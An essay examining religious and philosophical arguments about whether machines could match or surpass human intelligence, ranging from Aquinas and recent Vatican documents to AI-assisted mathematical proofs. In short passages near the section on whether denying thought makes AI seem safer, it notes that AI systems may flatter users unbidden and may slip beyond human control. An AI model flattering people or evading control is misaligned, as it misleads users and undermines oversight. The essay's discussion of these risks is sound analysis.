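Angels are still finite. Aquinas says that higher angels teach lower ones, and that no angel by itself knows people's secret thoughts or how undetermined future events will turn out. Even the angels who see God do not understand him completely, because he is infinitely knowable and no creature can know anything infinitely.

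A believer in this tradition therefore has to accept that a created mind could surpass ours, since an angel would easily meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. She can still deny that people could make such a mind, but only by arguing that a maker can't make something greater than itself or that matter cannot understand.

Aquinas thought that angels and human teachers, not only God, can help a human mind to understand. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he says that an angel can strengthen a person's intellect and present truths to it in the form of images. A human teacher can't strengthen her pupil's intellect, because all human minds are of the same grade, but she can lay out the steps from premises to a conclusion so that the pupil sees the connection. A computer tutor could do at least this much, whether or not it understood the lesson.

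Aquinas thought angels superior to people because they don't need to reason in steps. A computer that reached its answers through a billion steps a second would be doing what people do, only faster, so it would not resemble an angel. Someone who cares only about the answers will not find this difference very important.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. According to Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and presented it himself, which popes normally leave to a cardinal. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat beside him.

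In paragraphs 115 to 128 Leo discusses transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. He defends human finitude and insists that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He doesn't object to the wish to be "more than human", but holds that people authentically fulfil it through grace.

"Must never" expresses a prohibition, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a prediction. The phrase leaves open whether technology could surpass humanity. People usually forbid only what someone could do, but a priest might forbid a parishioner to try to summon the dead without thinking it possible. Leo's remark about grace does imply that no device could unite a person with God. That agrees with Aquinas, and it places no limit on what a device could do for someone's memory or mathematics.

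Earlier Catholic rulings on genetics are also about what people should do. In 1983 John Paul II set out conditions under which genetic alteration that isn't treatment might be acceptable. In 2008 the Vatican's doctrinal office rejected all such alteration. Neither ruling depended on the alterations being impossible, and John Paul II's conditions would have been pointless if they were.

Palladium contrasts Leo's humanism, in which people are finite and have a unique dignity, with the "Promethean" humanism of Silicon Valley. It illustrates the latter by quoting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hopes AI will speed up medicine enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want. Amodei adds that this may not be biologically possible. Like much of the religious criticism of transhumanism, the example is about lifespan, and someone could reject endless life and still welcome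 a better memory.

### Whether limits are defects

Critics of enhancement often argue that there is nothing wrong with being limited. In Christianity Today (2025), the theologian Miroslav Volf writes that there is beauty and goodness in "being human and no more", just as there is in being an eagle or a dolphin. He reasons that God, by becoming human, made human nature holy, with all its finitude and fragility. He is answering people who want to become posthuman, which Bostrom defines, according to Christianity Today, as exceeding the human maximum in some central capacity.

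*On the limits, imperfections and evils of the human condition*, a paper in Aquinas's tradition, also traces the dispute to how advocates of radical enhancement tend to treat limits as imperfections or evils. Aquinas distinguished limits from defects when discussing angels. An angel can't see God by its own power, but it isn't defective, because it lacks nothing that it ought to have. By the same reasoning, a man who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in his head isn't defective either.

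This is a good answer to anyone who despises ordinary human beings, but it doesn't show that enhancement is wrong, let alone impossible. A healthy woman who knows no Greek isn't defective either, and she may still learn it.

Other critics object to how transhumanists hope to be transformed. Church Life Journal's *Transhumanism's Exploitation of the Basic Human Need for Radical Transformation* says that Christians rely on Christ to overcome limits they can't overcome themselves, while transhumanists think they must do all the work. An article on Catholic Exchange traces transhumanism to the serpent in Eden, who promised "ye shall be as gods". It argues that this promise wasn't exactly a lie, since God always meant people to share in his nature, but that the serpent deceived them about how to get there. *Catholic Perspectives on Human Biotechnological Enhancement* cites the theologian Gerald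 McKenny, who makes a calmer version of this argument. He holds that both sides want to transcend their present state but disagree about what transcendence would be and how people can attain it.

The objection applies to someone who expects technology to save him, but hardly to a student who takes a pill only to remember her lecture notes.

*Transhumanism within the Natural Law* (2024) uses "Transhumanism" for the movement that wants people to take complete control of their fate, and "transhumanism" for simply using technology to go beyond what is typical of human beings. It regards the movement as incompatible with the Christian idea of grace. Aquinas judges an action by whether it helps people flourish as the rational animals they are. Knowing truth is part of flourishing, so an implant that helped with simple arithmetic could be good. It would be "nonnatural", as every tool and custom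 is, but not "unnatural", a word the natural law tradition keeps for things that turn people away from their proper ends.

The article builds on the work of the philosopher Jason Eberl, who also follows Aquinas. Eberl accepts cognitive and physical enhancements, with caveats. He is wary of enhancing emotions or morals, because a device that changed what people wanted might take away their power to decide for themselves. He would allow a device that helped people act on wishes they endorse, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. According to the article, he gives too much weight to the difference between such devices and older ways of improving people, such as education.

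It also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between enhancement and treatment. Adderall, a stimulant, helps people with attention deficits to concentrate, and lets some people without them concentrate unusually hard. An implant might greatly raise someone's IQ but leave it within the range of human genius. Anyone who holds that technology can restore reason but never raise it has to say whether the drug and the implant restore it or raise it.

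### Religious transhumanists

Some believers go further and regard enhancement as part of God's work. The Christian Transhumanist Association, an American group, teaches that God is renewing creation, including humanity, and that Christ calls people to take part. But it doesn't think that greater intelligence would automatically make people better. In its discussion of enhancing minds, the association's *CTA Theological Anthropology* lists the ways pride, envy and hatred corrupt thinking, and concludes that "Our greatest failures are not deficits of intellect but distortions of desire." It says that nobody has really conceived of a technology to correct this, whereas the Holy Spirit makes a real difference.

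This is close to Aquinas's view that love determines how well the blessed see God. The association differs from Leo mainly in holding that sharper minds are also worth seeking, provided moral and spiritual growth comes with them.

Mormon transhumanists have a more radical reason for optimism. Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement in 1830, taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter, so his followers do not accept that understanding is the act of an immaterial soul. He also taught that intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be". This would count against creating intelligence from nothing, but hardly against increasing the intelligence people already have. Latter-day Saints believe that people are God's children and can become like him. The Mormon Transhumanist Association counts scientific knowledge among the means God has provided for this.

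In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, Lincoln Cannon (2014), one of the association's founders, treats the secular futurist Ray Kurzweil as evidence that religion is evolving and not dying out. Kurzweil answered "not yet" when asked whether God exists, and Cannon quotes his view that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, and so towards what people have called God, without ever reaching it.

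Aquinas would have agreed that no finite mind reaches the infinite. But he would have denied that a mind comes closer to God simply by becoming more intelligent, since an angel, though far more intelligent than any human, needs the light of glory to see God just as we do. Many Latter-day Saints would also reject the claim that there is "not yet" a God, because they pray to a God who already exists.

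### A Catholic case for AI

A believer can also welcome intelligent machines without wanting to enhance people. In *Logos-Like Machines*, an article for the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Primeau (2026) argues that Christians should have expected AI and should welcome it, at least in theory, as a good thing. Primeau reasons that people create because they are made in the image of a creator, and that many of their inventions copy and extend nature, as a camera does the eye. The human intellect, in this account, mirrors the *Logos*, the divine reason, and is among the noblest things God has made, so people were bound to try to imitate it.

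Primeau understands why some Christians call the attempt blasphemous. He observes that Genesis traces metalworking to the descendants of Cain, the first murderer, and he thinks pride often drives human invention. He condemns transhumanism outright as a project infected with "diabolical ambition". He also calls AI only a "superficially convincing" imitation of the intellect, which suggests he accepts the possession claim.

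His comparison with the camera gives no reason to expect that the imitation will stay within human limits. A camera sees nothing, but astronomers use cameras to photograph galaxies too faint for the human eye to see.

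## Whether human and machine intelligence can be compared at all

Some religious writers deny that human and machine intelligence share anything by which they could be compared. A camera can outdo the eye because both pick up light, and we can ask which picks up more. On these writers' view, a machine can no more surpass human intelligence than a kilogram can surpass a metre. If they are right, a prediction of superintelligence is confused, but so is a believer's prediction that machines will never catch up with us.

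### The Vatican's case against a common scale

The fullest Catholic version of this view is in *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican note of January 2025. It begins with John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research and wanted to make machines behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a person. In paragraph 10 the Vatican objects that people who compare AI with human beings assume "intelligence" means the same thing in both. The Vatican regards human intelligence as a power of the whole person, and machine intelligence as only the ability to do certain things. It adds that AI researchers often presume they can break thinking down into steps for a machine to carry out.

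The Vatican has two complaints about Turing's conversation test. One is that it covers only particular intellectual tasks, and so leaves out abstraction, emotion, creativity and people's moral and religious sensibilities. That is unfair to Turing, who let the questioner ask about anything and gave a request for a sonnet as an example. The other is that the test doesn't assess how a machine arrives at its responses, which is true and was Turing's intention. Whether that matters depends on why someone is asking. A tourist who wants a menu translated needs only an accurate translation, but a woman choosing a husband also needs to know the thoughts and feelings behind what he says.

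The Vatican then gives its own account of human intelligence. It starts from Aquinas's distinction between the intellect's direct grasp of a truth and reason's step-by-step inference, but it uses "rational" to cover willing, loving, choosing and desiring as well, and even the bodily functions closely related to them. It also gives intelligence a purpose by calling it God's gift for taking in truth. In this account, people desire truth, and this desire keeps pushing reason beyond what it has already achieved. The note's examples of intelligence include a craftsman who sees a form that others can't in a block of material, and a friend who knows the right thing to say.

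Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University argues in a 2025 article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal that human intelligence differs in kind from machine intelligence. In his view, human intelligence includes love and will, belongs to a creature that is both body and spirit, and is exercised in relationships. He adds that the union of body and spirit differs in quality from the combination of hardware and software in even the most advanced robot.

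Aquinas noted that a word can have different but related senses. We call a man healthy, and we also call his diet healthy because it makes him so, but nobody asks whether the diet is healthier than the man. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35). If we call a machine intelligent only because intelligent people made it, as we might call a book clever, it would be odd to ask whether it is more intelligent than they are.

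Two things can differ in kind and still be measured on the same scale. James Watt rated his steam engines by how many horses they could replace, a comparison of work done that mill owners found useful. We can compare a program with a radiologist in the same way, by counting the tumours each finds and misses, regardless of what either understands. The Vatican itself makes such comparisons, granting that AI often rivals or surpasses people in the speed and skill with which it produces text and images, and that it can supersede them in fields such as medical diagnosis.

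The Vatican is also inconsistent about whether human and machine intelligence share a scale. Paragraph 33 calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality, but paragraph 32 describes AI's abilities as "only a fraction" of the human mind's, and a fraction is on the same scale as the whole. If machines are low on a shared scale, they might move up it, but if there is no such scale, no achievement could show whether a machine had caught up.

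### "Currently" and "never"

The Vatican limits some of its claims to present AI systems and makes others without any limit of time:

| Paragraph | Claim | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | AI can perform tasks but cannot think | No limit stated |
| 30 | Human intelligence differs from AI in evident ways | "current AI systems" |
| 31 | AI cannot leave a logical and mathematical framework, which has "inherent limitations" | All AI |
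| 32 | AI cannot replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships | "currently" |
| 33 | No device can match what people learn from an illness or a reconciliation | Any device "working solely with data" |
| 39 | Only the human being, and not the machine, is truly a moral agent | All machines |
| 61 | AI cannot genuinely experience empathy | All AI applications |

The word "currently" seems strange when applied to moral discernment. If no machine can be a moral agent, as the Vatican holds in paragraph 39, one might expect that no machine will ever discern right from wrong. Perhaps the Vatican means that no machine can yet produce the judgements a discerning person would, though a later machine might produce them and still not be a moral agent. On this reading, "currently" is part of a performance claim about today's systems, and the sentences with no time limit make the possession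 claim.

The argument in paragraph 31 is weaker than it looks, because a limit on how a system works need not limit what it achieves. A weather model only does mathematics, yet a farmer can use its forecast to decide when to bring in the hay. The forecast is just as useful even if, as a believer can say, the model doesn't know what rain is.

Banchoff thinks some of these sentences may not stay true. He writes that the claim about empathy "seems true now" but is far from certain to remain so. He also allows that the gulf between human and machine might close if scientists explained consciousness and free will by material causes and engineers could reproduce them. Yet he ends by predicting that the two kinds of intelligence will always be qualitatively different. A Catholic who accepts the doctrine of the soul can be sure of that prediction, but then has no reason to call the question of empathy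 uncertain.

In *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraphs 97 to 99 and 113), Pope Leo XIV grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computation, denies that it understands, and warns that statements about AI quickly go out of date. The warning surely applies to any list of what AI can and can't do, but the reader has to decide whether it also applies to the denial that AI understands. A new model might make that denial obsolete if it rests on how present systems work, but not if it rests on the doctrine that understanding belongs to a spiritual soul.

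### Accounts that don't rest human worth on reason

Evangelicals in the United States had already found a way to avoid most of this difficulty. In 2019 the ERLC, the public policy body of the Southern Baptist Convention, released a twelve-article statement of principles on AI that more than seventy evangelical leaders signed. They expected that future AI would "far surpass many human abilities", but held that no AI will ever be able to take over human moral responsibility or equal human beings in worth. So the limits they set for all future AI concern matters such as responsibility and worth, not most kinds of performance. The statement doesn't mention the soul or deny that machines can reason.

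ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 guide for churches, says that AI now routinely performs tasks that people once thought defined human intelligence, including reasoning and problem-solving. It holds that this does not threaten human dignity, because dignity comes from what God says about people and does not depend on their capacities. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), another Southern Baptist document, similarly bases the distinction between people and machines on the image of God.

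The Vatican also says that an unborn child and an unconscious patient have the same worth as anyone else, although neither can exercise reason. The evangelical *Image and Artifact* attributes the image of God to every human being regardless of intelligence. If worth depended on reasoning ability, a clever adult would be worth more than a baby, even without intelligent machines. These Christians therefore don't need the possession claim to protect human dignity, though they may have other reasons to believe it.

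Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, examined what would happen to the image of God if machines matched or outdid us at everything. He thinks that accounts based on the intellect were in trouble even before AI, because biologists have found rudiments of most human mental abilities in other animals. On the functional account, people bear God's image by ruling the earth on his behalf, and a superintelligence might rule it better. Dorobantu notes that this wouldn't be hard, since humans have ruled badly, as factory farming and the heating of the atmosphere show. He replies with the teaching of the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae that people have a priestly calling to raise the whole world towards God, and not merely to manage it. A believer could also reply that ruling the earth is an office that depends on appointment, just as a civil servant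 doesn't become the minister by understanding the department better than the minister does.

Dorobantu prefers the view that people bear God's image in their relationships with him and with each other. He argues that these relationships depend on vulnerability. People need each other because they can be hurt and will die, whereas a machine with backup copies of itself risks very little. Christians believe that God himself became vulnerable in Jesus. So being like God does not mean being more intelligent, and people can admit that they are "certainly not the apex of rationality" and still bear his image.

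Another of his reasons looks weaker now. He expected advanced AI to be coldly rational, and so unlikely to fall in love or do other unwise but human things. Systems that learn from human writing are not much like that in conversation, and Banchoff expects that some people will come to treat them as trusted friends. Dorobantu also does not rule out that a machine could have a self, since nobody has a convincing theory of what gives a person one.

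The Vatican denies that there is a scale on which machines could surpass humans. Dorobantu accepts that such a scale exists but denies that anything sacred depends on it. His position is easier to defend, because no achievement by a machine would undermine it.

### A superintelligence the doctrine allows

Suppose a company builds a system that designs drugs, negotiates treaties and plans military campaigns better than any person or institution, but loves nobody and does not want things as a person does. By the Vatican's definition, the system is not rational, so it has not surpassed human reason. It would still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the Vatican's definition would not change the outcome of its military campaigns.

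The broader the definition of reason, the less we learn about a machine from the claim that it lacks reason. If reason includes bodily functions, a machine without a living body lacks it however many theorems the machine proves. This is a legitimate use of the word, and it describes something people have and machines don't, but we can't infer from it which theorems the machine will prove.

A defender of the broad definition may answer that a mind performs better if it has love and will. For example, a doctor who cares about her patients may notice a symptom that a bored one would miss. This is probably true of doctors, but it doesn't follow that a machine would need to care. Fear keeps many drivers under the speed limit, but a device that limits the engine can do the same without fear. The answer also turns the difference in kind into a prediction about performance, which results could refute.

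The claim that there is no common scale is much more convincing for acts whose value depends on who does them. A machine might write a better apology than a man who owes his wife one, but it can't be sorry on his behalf, and she may reasonably prefer his clumsy version. The Vatican's example of the friend who knows the right thing to say is partly like this, since we value the words for coming from the friend, and no progress in AI would change that. But forecasts of superintelligence are mostly about work like designing reactors or finding flaws in software, which people value for its results.

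### Moving the goalposts

Someone who has followed AI for a few decades may suspect critics of changing the standards for intelligence to exclude machines. Critics once said that a machine would need real intelligence to play chess or hold a conversation, and they changed the requirement when machines did these things. Dorobantu agrees that the standards keep shifting, and quotes McCarthy's complaint that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would have astonished people fifty years ago, but people now regard it as an ordinary app because they know roughly how it works.

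It can be fair to change the standard for intelligence. A teacher who learns that pupils can pass her spelling test by copying should write a different test. When computers mastered chess by examining enormous numbers of positions, people learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Dorobantu similarly treats AI's results as evidence about which abilities matter most to being human.

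The Vatican's distinction between intellect and reason is an old one, though. Aquinas drew it in the thirteenth century, and Boethius had drawn a similar one some seven hundred years earlier, so it was not devised to exclude computers.

Aquinas considered a case that looks like reasoning without a reasoner. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had chosen it by elimination. Aquinas replied that the reason on display belongs to God, who made the hound, just as an arrow's straight flight displays the archer's reason and a clock's movements display the clockmaker's. The Vatican gives much the same answer when it calls AI a product of human intelligence.

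This is a good defence, but it covers only the intellect. The Vatican also calls creativity and "semantic understanding" distinctly human. A person who sees a machine produce something that looks creative may reasonably ask whether "creative" still means what it did. Earlier lists of distinctly human abilities, such as the one the ERLC recalls, had to get shorter.

The defence also leaves open how much a thing without intellect can do. Aquinas set no limit on what the hound could do, since he attributed its apparent cleverness to a maker who knows everything. His answer applies well to a clock, whose maker understands every wheel, but less well to a system like AlphaZero, which played better chess than its makers could have taught it.

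The defence also doesn't explain how to recognise an intellect. *Image and Artifact* takes the most extreme position here. One of its articles denies that a system's appearing to understand is any evidence of a subject who understands. Anyone who accepts this can't be accused of raising the standard as machines improve, but only because no performance could ever meet it. The argument over whether present models understand anything therefore has no bearing on this position. People who hold it also need some other reason to think their neighbours have minds, perhaps that their neighbours are human.

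Dorobantu uses the goalposts charge to raise a more troubling worry, that if we stop calling things intelligent once we understand how they work, a complete science of the brain might lead us to stop respecting people. He takes this as another reason to base human dignity on relationships rather than on what people are like inside.

### Whether denying thought makes AI seem safer

Benanti denies that any computation can yield wisdom, yet he is among the Catholics most worried about superintelligence. He fears that people will set up "a new, lifeless authority" by building systems they can't control or by handing over too many of their decisions. He believes machines should never decide whom to kill, whether in war, in courts or in hospitals. He also wants developers, companies and governments to answer for what their systems do, without using the systems' obscurity as an excuse.

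The denial that machines think supports this part of Benanti's case. If a machine really were wiser than any judge, there would be some reason to let it pass sentence. But someone who believes that it understands neither guilt nor mercy has a reason to refuse, and that reason holds however much the machine's record improves. *Image and Artifact* similarly warns that a machine can't become a god but people may treat it as one.

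But a person who hears that machines can't think may also conclude that they can't do much harm. The reader who commented below Benanti's essay that nobody knows what souls do also worried that people would assume AI could never be creative enough to pose certain dangers. The reader added that it would be unwise to torture something merely because we believed it had no soul, so a mistaken denial might harm the machine as well as us. Banchoff thinks the Vatican's distinction tempers both hopes and fears about human-level AI. It should temper the fear that machines will make people worthless, but it has no bearing on the fear that someone will use one to design a virus.

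In *RTMH*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, makes a stronger complaint about *Magnifica Humanitas*. He calls Leo's denial that AIs can think the encyclical's central error. He argues that Leo doesn't see what AI could become and so deals only with relatively mundane, though serious, dangers. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah endorsed the encyclical at its launch but disagreed with paragraph 99 on this point. Ahmed, in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI*, reports that Olah described some of what happens inside AI models as "mysterious, even unsettling".

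"Mundane" isn't quite fair, since Ahmed also reports Leo's argument that some autonomous weapons are already slipping beyond meaningful human control, and his call to "disarm" AI by ending the competition to build it. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a speech of 30 October 2026 in which Leo said that AI's future is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes reject its uses. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" that month. He evidently didn't think the Church's view of machine minds ruled it out as an ally.

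Mowshowitz is right, though, that the denial can lead to a mistake about control. In paragraph 45 of its note, the Vatican acknowledges that people may lose some of their control over AI as models learn more independently, but it also assures readers that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". This seems to follow from the view that machines have no will, since something without a will can't choose its own goals.

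A machine will not necessarily do what its makers meant. Dorobantu warns that machines might harm people while trying to do exactly what people asked, because what is obvious to a human may not be obvious to a computer. For example, a system that learns to please its users may flatter them, although nobody assigned it that goal. We can expect such failures without believing that the system thinks.

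## What machine performance has and has not settled

A believer who says only that machines lack understanding does not predict what they will do. Other defenders of the objection have named things that machines could not do, or had not done and seemed unlikely to do, and we can compare those claims with what machines have done since.

### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes described two ways to tell a machine from a person. The first was to talk to it. He could imagine a machine that, when touched, asked what the person wanted or cried out that it was being hurt, but not one that could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". The second was to watch how it performed other tasks. He thought a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act through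 understanding.

Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action. He therefore thought it "for all practical purposes impossible" for one machine to have enough organs to deal with everything that comes up in a human life.

Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, points out that Descartes thought the human body was a machine that could store memories, have appetites and adjust its responses with experience, all without the soul. On Wheeler's reading, Descartes pictured a machine as a collection of special-purpose systems, each able to adapt within its own field, and denied that any such collection could be as flexible as a person. Wheeler adds that Descartes could conceive of a machine that was not divided into special-purpose parts, but believed that none existed.

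A language model is arguably a machine of that other sort. Training tunes its billions of adjustable numbers together on writing about every subject, so the same numbers contribute to answers about the weather and about Spinoza. Descartes's argument about the number of organs therefore doesn't apply to it.

Machines have passed the conversation test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges type for five minutes with a person and a program and then say which was the person. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, the judges identified it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Descartes required only a sensible answer, which is an easier standard. Chatbots sometimes make things up, but so do some of the people he thought could meet it.

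No machine has passed the other test. No robot yet copes with everything that an ordinary adult handles in a day.

Progress also seems weaker on tasks that have no agreed right answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Descartes expected machines to be this uneven because he thought they would need a separate organ for each skill. Today's gaps seem to have other causes, such as the difficulty of training a system on tasks that nobody can mark. These gaps are a reason to think that machines have not caught up with us everywhere, but Descartes's argument no longer gives a reason to think that they can't.

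### Dembski's list

William Dembski's claims were more modest. His 2002 reply to Ray Kurzweil ended with four things he had not found neural networks or evolutionary computation to do: understand language better than a three-year-old does, compose a Chopin prelude, solve the frame problem, or invent a complex device that works only when all its parts are in place. This list described the machines of 2002. Dembski allowed that Kurzweil might prove right, though the prospect didn't worry him. A year later, in an interview with Evangelicals Now, he was firmer and called Kurzweil's forecast "a pipe dream".

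Machines now far exceed a three-year-old, the standard Dembski chose, in any use of language that we can observe. They can summarise a lease, for example, which no toddler can do. Dembski could reply that the machines don't understand the lease, but that would make a three-year-old a strange standard, because on that view the machines of 2002 understood nothing and today's are no closer to a three-year-old than they were.

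The Chopin prelude was also a poor choice because in the 1990s the composer David Cope had already written a program that produced mazurkas in Chopin's style, and some trained listeners mistook one for Chopin's own work. But Cope's program recombined parts of Chopin's pieces, and Dembski had asked for preludes written "from scratch, not just by copying them". Newer systems learn from a great deal of music and can write a passable piano piece in Chopin's style. If Dembski meant a prelude as good as Chopin's, hardly any human composer would meet that standard either.

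The frame problem is the problem of how a reasoner knows what an action leaves unchanged. Someone who moves a cup doesn't check whether the walls are still the same colour. Early AI researchers tried to write this knowledge down as rules and found they had to list everything that stays the same. Language models handle most everyday cases without a list, because they have learned from text what usually matters. They still overlook things a person would not, so engineers have arguably got round the problem without solving it.

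AI systems now write programs that stop working if someone deletes any one of several functions. Dembski may have been thinking of physical devices, where it is harder to separate the machine's contribution from that of the engineers who used it.

By 2024 he was no longer relying on such a list. Mind Matters (2024), a site that publishes criticism of AI, summarises a series in which he held that human intelligence is "fundamentally different" from machine intelligence and discussed the problems that would arise when people had to share the road with self-driving cars. Like the Vatican, he was claiming a difference in kind, so a better chatbot does not refute him.

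### Žalec's case against superintelligence

The most careful recent forecast from a religious setting is *Človeški podobna umetna inteligenca in superinteligenca* (Žalec 2024), a paper in a theological quarterly by the Slovenian philosopher Bojan Žalec. It argues that neither human-like AI nor superintelligence is likely to appear. Žalec's premises are not theological, and he doesn't hold the possession claim in its usual form, since he thinks deep learning systems really are intelligent, though not in the human way.

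He relies on Erik Larson, an American computer scientist, for his case against human-like AI. Larson argues that a learning system succeeds only because its designers have fitted it to a task, which makes it worse at other tasks. A system that learns to recognise faces doesn't also learn to calculate taxes. Larson also points to abduction, which is inference from a fact to a possible explanation. A doctor who sees spots and knows that measles causes them suspects measles. Larson says deep learning is statistics, which uses induction, or generalising from cases. Nobody knows how to describe abduction or intuition well enough for an engineer to build them.

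Žalec adds that people choose which problems to work on, whereas a machine works only on problems it is given. He cites Aristotle's remark that a master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to do, and says that human intelligence is the master's and AI's is the slave's. In his view, a machine can't even refuse an order in any meaningful sense.

Žalec argues against superintelligence by drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that no intelligence is truly general, that it is always suited to a particular situation, and that much of it lies outside the individual, in tools and culture. Žalec also observes that human intelligence has existed for a very long time without turning itself into anything greater, and asks why a machine at our level should do better.

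The point about narrowness has become much less convincing. A single language model can now describe a photograph, explain a tax form and write a program, though no one designed it separately for each task. The point about intuition assumes that engineers must be able to describe an ability before they can produce it, but AlphaZero's makers produced good judgement in chess without ever describing it. Chris Olah made the same observation about language models at the launch of Pope Leo's encyclical, saying that people understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, but that AI models are "grown" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026).

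Žalec's remarks on choosing problems have held up better, because people still decide most of what these systems work on. His question about machines improving themselves also remains a good one, although engineers can copy and alter a machine within days, an advantage our ancestors lacked. His main forecast has not failed, since no system yet exceeds people in virtually every domain, as Bostrom's definition requires. But developments since 2024, especially in mathematics, have weakened several of his reasons for that forecast.

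### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, turn up irregularly. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann found a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. Its accuracy depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann guessed that all of these zeros lie on one straight line, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. There are infinitely many zeros, so nobody could prove this by checking them one at a time.

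On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran it through several independent checkers, some of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the actual hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembled it.

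*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note by Alpöge on his and Claude's roles. Alpöge chose the route: he had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

Alpöge gave one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and one proof relied on multiplicity, the number of times over that a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. He and Claude had come to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make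 other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The proposal looks much like abduction, because it was a guess at what would have to be true for the argument to work. Larson could call it a lucky association between patterns in old papers, but a system that makes such lucky associations often enough has the useful part of abduction, even if it lacks other parts.

A very good mathematician guided the machine's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". An unfinished draft of another proof, more than 900 pages long, became public on the same day as the machine's. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it without AI for almost twelve years. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, found it credible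 and without major gaps, so people may have been able to prove the hypothesis without a machine.

This does little to support the performance claim, since a machine finished first and outran its own guide. A defender might now say that no machine could have done it alone, but that is a narrower claim and may not hold for long.

Like believers, some experts underestimated machines. The mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA suggested in October 2026 that the proof would need something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Understanding AI reports that professional forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another problem of this rank by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

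### Matrix multiplication

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published a result on matrix multiplication in which people played a smaller part. Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, in graphics and in AI. The schoolbook method for multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and by 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The exponent could not go below 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, but nobody knew whether it could get that low.

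The number of multiplications needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as a power of *n*, and that exponent cannot be as low as 2. In October, OpenAI published a method that brings it as close as one likes to 9/4, or 2.25. The November paper proves that no method can beat 9/4, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. Any exact method must use at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million, against a trillion for the schoolbook method. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with writing both papers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2 at all.

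The proof depends on a seemingly unrelated question about how hard it is to check whether a list contains the same item twice. If computers could multiply matrices faster than 9/4 allows, one could use the saving to combine the circuits that check many separate lists and make them smaller than such circuits can be.

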